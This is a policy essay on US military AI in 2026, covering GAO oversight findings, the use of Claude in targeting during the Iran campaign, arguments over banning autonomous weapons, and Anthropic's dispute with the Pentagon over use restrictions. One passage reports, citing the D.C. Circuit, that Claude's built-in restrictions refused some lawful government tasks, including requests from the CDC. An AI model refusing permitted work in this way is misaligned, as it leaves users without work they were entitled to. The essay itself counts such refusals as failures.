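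A board created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy can also waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, consider much of this deregulation overdue but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it is now adopting so quickly. The strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. To support a claim within those 30 days that a model makes no more than one error in 10,000 cases, testers would have to score 1,000 cases a day and find no errors. Trump's June memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it neither assigns an office to check this nor funds the work.

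Congress could put some requirements beyond the board's reach by writing them into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo issued two months later set deadlines for organising it.

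### The GAO's findings on oversight

In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon oversees its AI. *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, including target recognition and Maven, which finds objects in images and video. The Pentagon's approach to keeping such systems safe and lawful, which it calls "Responsible AI", is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021, which emphasise oversight, verification and continued monitoring.

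The division that promotes these guidelines had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project:

| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
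| Had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Identifying risks is part of good testing, so the first answer does not indicate failure. The third answer is more worrying because distribution shift is hard to detect without monitoring. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, the share of all 378 whose requirements departed from the tenets could be from about 12% to 74%.

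The officials were not breaking binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The GAO recommended that the chief AI office clarify who is responsible for what and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to the United States than imperfectly aligned systems.

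### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The largest known use of a general-purpose model in targeting came during the US campaign against Iran in early 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. It helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

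These figures show that the military used the system on a large scale, but they measure speed and volume, not accuracy. To calculate an error rate, investigators would need to know which targets the system recommended, what a person changed, and what was actually at each site. Attackers often can't visit a site after a strike, and the strike may destroy the evidence.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, raised questions about AI targeting. The strike is established, but without evidence of what the AI system recommended, the claim that AI caused it remains an allegation. The mistake could also have come from an out-of-date database, a person's misreading of an image or a weapon that missed, and each cause would need a different remedy.

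Critics also allege that people approved targets too quickly to check them. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic makes the concern plausible. If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes, which might be enough for a real check. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book on Maven, 20 teams would have less than six minutes.

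A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the model. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. A hurried reviewer would have had little reason to double-check the Air Force's experimental target recogniser, which reported 90% confidence but was right about a quarter of the time.

Despite these risks, the senior review in Directive 3000.09 does not cover this kind of use. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes other autonomous systems. Software in a weapon may also find, identify and prioritise targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. A model that recommends 1,000 targets to people who approve them is therefore decision support, and a missile fired at one of those targets is at most semi-autonomous. The classification depends on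 whether a person makes the decision, regardless of how long they have or how often they disagree with the model.

CSIS argues that the military should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring software like Maven within the rules. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego's office asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems, and also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

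A more useful test would measure the people and the model together. Evaluators could insert known false targets, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, into realistic exercises and count how many the reviewers approve at different review speeds. If reviewers caught every one of 300 varied false targets, the upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be 1%. Patriot's developers could have run a similar test with friendly aircraft before 2003.

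### Arguments for and against a ban

Better testing would not satisfy everyone. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It wants strict limits on the rest, including on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to "serious ethical, legal, accountability, and security concerns".

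The argument about unpredictability is that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when, because that depends on its sensors and surroundings. This objection would weaken if developers could show that a weapon's effects were predictable within a stated area and period, and the ICRC's proposed limits resemble an operating envelope for that purpose. But enemies adapt, which makes such evidence hard to obtain and soon out of date.

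The argument from dignity applies even to a weapon that never makes mistakes. On this view, killing a person is a grave moral decision that another person should make and answer for, and a machine that fires because sensor readings match a profile treats its victim as data. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the issue as one of human agency, meaning which decisions people should never delegate. Critics can reply that artillery and mines also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, and that a civilian may care more about surviving than about who made the decision. Supporters of a ban can answer that the ideal should not be abandoned just because existing weapons already fall short of it.

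Campaigners also fear a gap in responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians unexpectedly, the commander may not have been able to foresee it, the programmer did not intend it, and nobody can punish a machine. A written operating envelope could close part of this gap, because a commander who used the weapon outside it would be clearly at fault. But even a well-tested weapon will sometimes make mistakes inside the envelope, and it would still be unsettled who is responsible for those.

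Opponents of a ban reply that a sufficiently accurate machine could save lives. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* suggests that autonomous systems might distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid hitting civilians by mistake. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that some objections rest on misunderstandings of technology and military operations. It also points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades.

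If autonomous weapons choose targets more accurately than people do, banning them would result in some avoidable deaths. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 5% of strikes and a machine does so in 2%. In 1,000 strikes, the machine would make 20 mistakes instead of 50. But if the machine made strikes easier and the military carried out 3,000, it would make 60 mistakes. A lower failure rate per strike therefore does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths in a war.

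The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians also needs evidence from the hardest cases. Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender, or that a man with a rifle is a farmer guarding his animals. The claim is strongest for weapons used against missiles, ships or radars in places with few civilians, and the ICRC would limit most of those weapons rather than ban them. It is weakest for weapons used against people, which the ICRC would ban.

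### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most support. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists ten countries, including the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom, that have consistently resisted calls to negotiate binding rules. In 2019, the talks produced nonbinding guiding principles.

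The governments later gave an expert group until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group met again in March, days after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards.

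Negotiators have also struggled with the phrase "meaningful human control". An April article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague and contentious, and proposes "mindful" to emphasise deliberate, conscious judgment. Changing the adjective would not give inspectors anything specific to check. They could more easily test compliance with a rule that specified the time available for each decision, or the independent information a reviewer must have.

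### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments already accept one rule of the kind campaigners want. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

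Testing could not justify handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. To show with 95% confidence that a system would order a mistaken launch less than once in 1,000 years, its developers would need 3,000 years of realistic operation without one. Simulations could run faster, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to check them against. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. That expectation gave him a reason from outside the system to doubt it, which the Patriot crew did not have.

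Neither commitment makes an exception for a system that proves accurate enough, because people want a political leader to decide whether to start a nuclear war and to answer for that decision. The main practical objection to extending the rule to every weapon is speed. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may have no time to approve each shot, whereas a president who waits for confirmation can still retaliate with missiles from submarines. The objection is much weaker for weapons that target individual people, because the attacker can usually wait.

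## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and two kinds of limit

The rule that people must control nuclear launches is a policy-based prohibition, since it applies however accurate a launch system is. EASA's ceiling on machine-learned aircraft components is a capability-based limit, which the agency expects to revisit as methods improve. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models, and the Pentagon barred it as a supplier. Anthropic defended one restriction mainly on capability grounds and the other on values.

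### From the January strategy to the courts

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

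Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense now uses, he wrote that the military must use models free from company policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. According to the GAO, the strategy made freedom from such policies part of what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI".

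On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

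The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of an adversary. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first.

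The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, upheld the exclusion under this law. They held that Anthropic's motives made no difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

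On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other companies' models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

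Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, although unpredictability came up in both cases. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is therefore a weak reason for excluding one supplier while using its competitors, and a much better reason for not letting any such model fire a weapon, which is close to what Anthropic had argued.

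### What other companies accepted

Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's published terms allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said it would also keep its own technical safeguards. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". xAI and Google also accepted terms based on lawful use, according to press reports.

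Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed version of its contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). A low refusal rate is a poor target for a system that may have to abstain. For example, a model that is unsure whether a vehicle is an ambulance should decline to classify it. A sensible contract would count such abstentions separately from refusals to do a lawful task.

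### Two objections that age differently

Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions in his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not reject them in principle. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

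Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of every American's life. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

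As models improve, the reliability objection weakens and the surveillance objection becomes stronger. Suppose 100,000 people attend protests in a city, and an agency asks a model to identify them from purchased location data. A poor model names 40,000 of the protesters and 20,000 people who were somewhere else. A better model names 99,000 protesters and only 100 other people, which gives the agency a nearly complete list of protesters. No accuracy test could show that this use is acceptable, because the harm comes from identifying protesters accurately.

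The two objections overlap more than the statement suggests. The California court describes emails in which Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason against surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. That problem could be fixed, but the objection based on democratic values would remain. Anthropic's usage policy likewise describes its prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", although readiness is not the main problem with mass surveillance.

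Part of the objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if the models improved. Amodei wrote that these weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. In a January essay, he had called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More reliable weapons would increase that danger, because a government that had them would need fewer soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order.

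### Limits based on capability

A capability-based limit turns part of a political argument into a question that a test can help answer. If Anthropic says a model confuses ambulances with troop carriers too often, the Pentagon can run the model on pictures of both and count the errors. The two sides can agree on the error count even if they disagree about the war.

The same limit can also apply to every customer. A model that confuses the two vehicles will do so for any army that uses the same cameras in the same conditions, so the developer does not have to decide which governments to trust. Amodei argued along these lines in an email of 15 January, writing that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Because evidence can lift the limit, both sides have a reason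 to pay for better tests.

These advantages depend on a test and a threshold, and Anthropic does not appear to have published either for autonomous weapons. Amodei's statement gives no error rate, describes no experiment, and sets no passing result. According to the California court, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its judgment rested on Claude's training and testing, but the ruling contains no figures. Without a threshold, the Pentagon cannot know what it would have to show, so in practice the limit works like an indefinite prohibition. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgment, but it may well be right, since nobody has published evidence that a general-purpose model can select targets safely without human approval.

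Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen the model's general weaknesses, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon has seen how Claude handles military work, because it and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use, comparing its answers on realistic tasks with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

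Neither the developer nor the Pentagon is a good sole judge of whether a model is ready. A developer that dislikes a use can keep asking for more evidence, and one that is losing contracts can decide too early that its model is ready. The Pentagon wants the capability, and its January strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove.

Even an honest developer may struggle to judge a customer's use. As with the landing camera, the error rate a model must achieve depends on the rest of the system. A model might be safe enough to aim a gun at drones over open sea, with a separate radar check on every target, but far too unreliable to pick out fighters in a city. Amodei's statement covers all fully autonomous weapons without distinguishing between such uses. Manufacturers do limit how customers use their products. IDx-DR's maker specified one camera,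 but it had trial results for that camera, and the FDA reviewed the limit.

Anthropic's limit also tracks the risk of error only loosely. Its terms allowed decision support, such as Claude's role in the Iran targeting, even though a hurried reviewer may catch few of the model's mistakes. A limit based only on reliability would also have to cover hurried human approval.

Critics may suspect that Anthropic was presenting a moral objection as a technical one. There is some evidence for this. The company told the court that giving up its restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and the judge referred to its "practical and moral reasons" for them. But Anthropic also offered joint research that might resolve the technical objection, which a company looking for a pretext would have little reason to do. It probably holds both objections, which is not dishonest, but it should say which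 restrictions would remain if a model passed a fair test. Otherwise it may have to invent a new technical objection once the old one is answered, or approve a use it still considers wrong.

### Prohibitions based on policy

With a prohibition, nobody has to estimate a failure rate, so there is no need to collect test cases, agree on what counts as an error, or wait for 30,000 error-free decisions. The prohibition also stays the same when a developer releases a new model, which matters because the Pentagon wants new models quickly.

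Prohibitions can also cover uses that become more harmful as the model gets better at them. Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A model's instructions for making nerve gas would do little harm if they were useless but could help kill thousands if they were reliable. For such uses, which include mass surveillance, evidence of greater capability is a reason to tighten the restriction.

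A prohibition still needs a way to detect violations. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

The main political objection is that a private company should not constrain an elected government. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". But a supplier that refuses a contract term vetoes only the use of its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. The objection would be much stronger if every leading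 developer imposed the same restriction, because the government could not then avoid it by switching to another leading developer.

Prohibitions can also lead to deaths if they bar a safer system. Suppose 200 drones attack a base. A crew that must approve every shot stops 85% of them, so 30 get through, while an automatic system stops 95%, so only ten do. A rule against all fully autonomous weapons would mean damage from 20 more drones, even if tests had shown that the automatic system never fired at anything but the attacking drones.

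The wording is also ambiguous. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. If a commander marks out ten square kilometres and sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds there in the next hour, the drone is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because no operator selects the individual tanks. Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about whether it meets Amodei's definition, since a person chose the place, the time and the type of target. "Mass" surveillance is ambiguous too. It clearly includes tracking the whole population and excludes tracking one suspect with a warrant, but a search of everyone who passed through an airport could fall on either side.

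### The argument that lawfulness is enough

The Pentagon holds that it should be free to use a model for anything the law allows. The strongest version of this argument starts with accountability. Congress writes the laws, courts interpret them, and voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but the public does not elect Anthropic's executives. If the law permits the government to buy too much data about Americans, Congress should change the law for every agency and supplier, because a clause in one company's contract stops protecting people once the government buys from another company.

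Soldiers also need to know what their equipment will do. If five suppliers each write their own restrictions, a commander has to remember five sets of rules during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting to have the military phone the company for exceptions in real time. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a system that needed a company's permission during an attack would be unreliable when soldiers most needed it.

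Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Still, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For a user, an unexpected refusal is a failure and should be counted along with wrong answers.

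This argument is persuasive about who should make the final decision, but less so about reliability, because a model may still do a lawful task badly. The laws of war require an attacker to take precautions but do not specify how often a target recogniser may be wrong. The Pentagon also writes some of the rules it would have to obey, and it can weaken or waive the testing standards in Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress.

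Aviation handles the same problem without giving the manufacturer a veto over each flight. Boeing proposes the limits in the flight manual and supplies the evidence, and the regulator makes them binding on pilots. If Congress or the Pentagon did the same for AI in weapons, "lawful use" would require staying within a tested envelope, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons would disappear.

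### A prohibition that evidence can lift

A mixed rule forbids a use until someone produces evidence specified in advance by the rule. The FDA regulates medical devices roughly this way, although it can negotiate what evidence each device needs. The table compares the mixed rule with the two simpler kinds.

| | Capability-based limit | Policy-based prohibition | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends it | Evidence of reliability | A change of policy | Evidence that meets a threshold fixed in advance |
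| What its authors must define | What counts as reliable | The forbidden use | The forbidden use, the test and the threshold |
| Main weakness | The judge can keep asking for more evidence | It may bar a safer system | A badly chosen test can approve a dangerous one |
| Where it fits best | Uses that are harmful mainly when the system fails | Uses that are harmful when the system succeeds | Uses with grave but measurable failures |

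For autonomous weapons, the mixed rule would give each side something it wanted. Anthropic would not have to supply a model for a weapon until someone had shown it was safe. The Pentagon would know what it had to prove, and once it had done so, no company could reopen the question during an operation.

The rule still requires a value judgment. A threshold of one mistaken attack in 10,000 encounters means accepting some deaths, and a testing laboratory has no special authority to accept them. In a democracy, that choice belongs to elected officials or people who answer to them, as Levy and Perl argue about civilian systems. Once they had set a threshold, a company could disagree with it and refuse the contract, but could not claim that there was no threshold.

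A mixed rule can also become circular, because it forbids use until there is realistic evidence, and that evidence comes from use. Developers can gather some evidence from simulations and exercises. They can then run the weapon in the field with its trigger disconnected, record what it would have attacked, and compare this with what was there. This resembles the trial of a sepsis model whose alerts nobody sees. The field test would not show how an enemy adapts once the weapon begins to fire, so the first real use should be small and closely supervised.

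Mass surveillance does not fit this kind of rule, because the objection to it would remain however accurate the system proved in testing. A government could instead make lifting the prohibition depend on a legal safeguard against abuse, such as a law requiring a warrant before an agency combines purchased records about a person.

### What the rule would specify for one weapon

Suppose the Pentagon wants a gun that protects bases by shooting down small drones without waiting for human approval. The worst likely mistake is to fire at a friendly aircraft, as Patriot missile batteries did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US and allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that 30-day campaign. If each flight passed one of these guns once, and the guns mistakenly attacked one in every 10,000, they would attack about four friendly aircraft.

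To expect no more than one such mistake in ten campaigns, the Pentagon would need an error rate of one in 410,000 encounters. By the rule of three, testers would have to run about 1.2 million varied encounters without a mistake. But narrower operating conditions can reduce the testing needed. If commanders switched the guns on only during drone attacks, and kept most of their own aircraft away, perhaps 400 flights would pass a gun in the whole campaign. The required rate would then be one in 4,000, which testers could support with 12,000 encounters without a mistake.

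With these invented figures, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Shoot down uncrewed drones that approach a base |
| Conditions | Desert sites far from civilian air routes; named radar and cameras; visibility above a stated distance; a named commander activates the gun for up to two hours |
| Attacks on crewed aircraft | Upper confidence bound of one in 4,000 encounters |
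| Missed drones | Upper confidence bound of 5% |
| Evidence | 12,000 varied encounters with crewed aircraft and no attacks on them; 155 live drones with no more than three missed |
| Leaving the envelope | The gun stops firing and alerts the crew if its sensors disagree or visibility falls too low |
| Tester | An office independent of both the developer and the buyer, using cases that neither has seen |
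| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the model, the sensors or the enemy's tactics change |

Most of the 12,000 encounters would have to be simulated, so the tester would need to check the simulator against recordings of real flights. The encounters would also have to be distinct, not 12,000 variants of one helicopter approach. A separate team should try to fool the gun, for example by jamming the gun's radar or making a drone look like a helicopter. If the team succeeds, the developer has to fix the fault and restart the count of encounters.

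The expiry terms conflict with the Pentagon's wish for the newest models. The simulated tests could run again for each release, but shooting at 155 live drones every month would be slow and expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court, in upholding the designation, wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". That is reasonable for office work, but a weapon might be safer with a year-old model that has passed its tests than with a newer one that has not. The Pentagon could keep the older model in the gun and use the latest one elsewhere.

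The same form would be much harder to complete for a weapon that hunts fighters in a city. Whoever filled it in would have to define who counts as a fighter and when a fighter is surrendering, in terms that a tester could score. Experts would disagree about many cases, and enemy fighters would try to look like civilians. Until the experts agreed on what counts as a mistake, nobody could produce the required evidence, and the weapon would remain forbidden.
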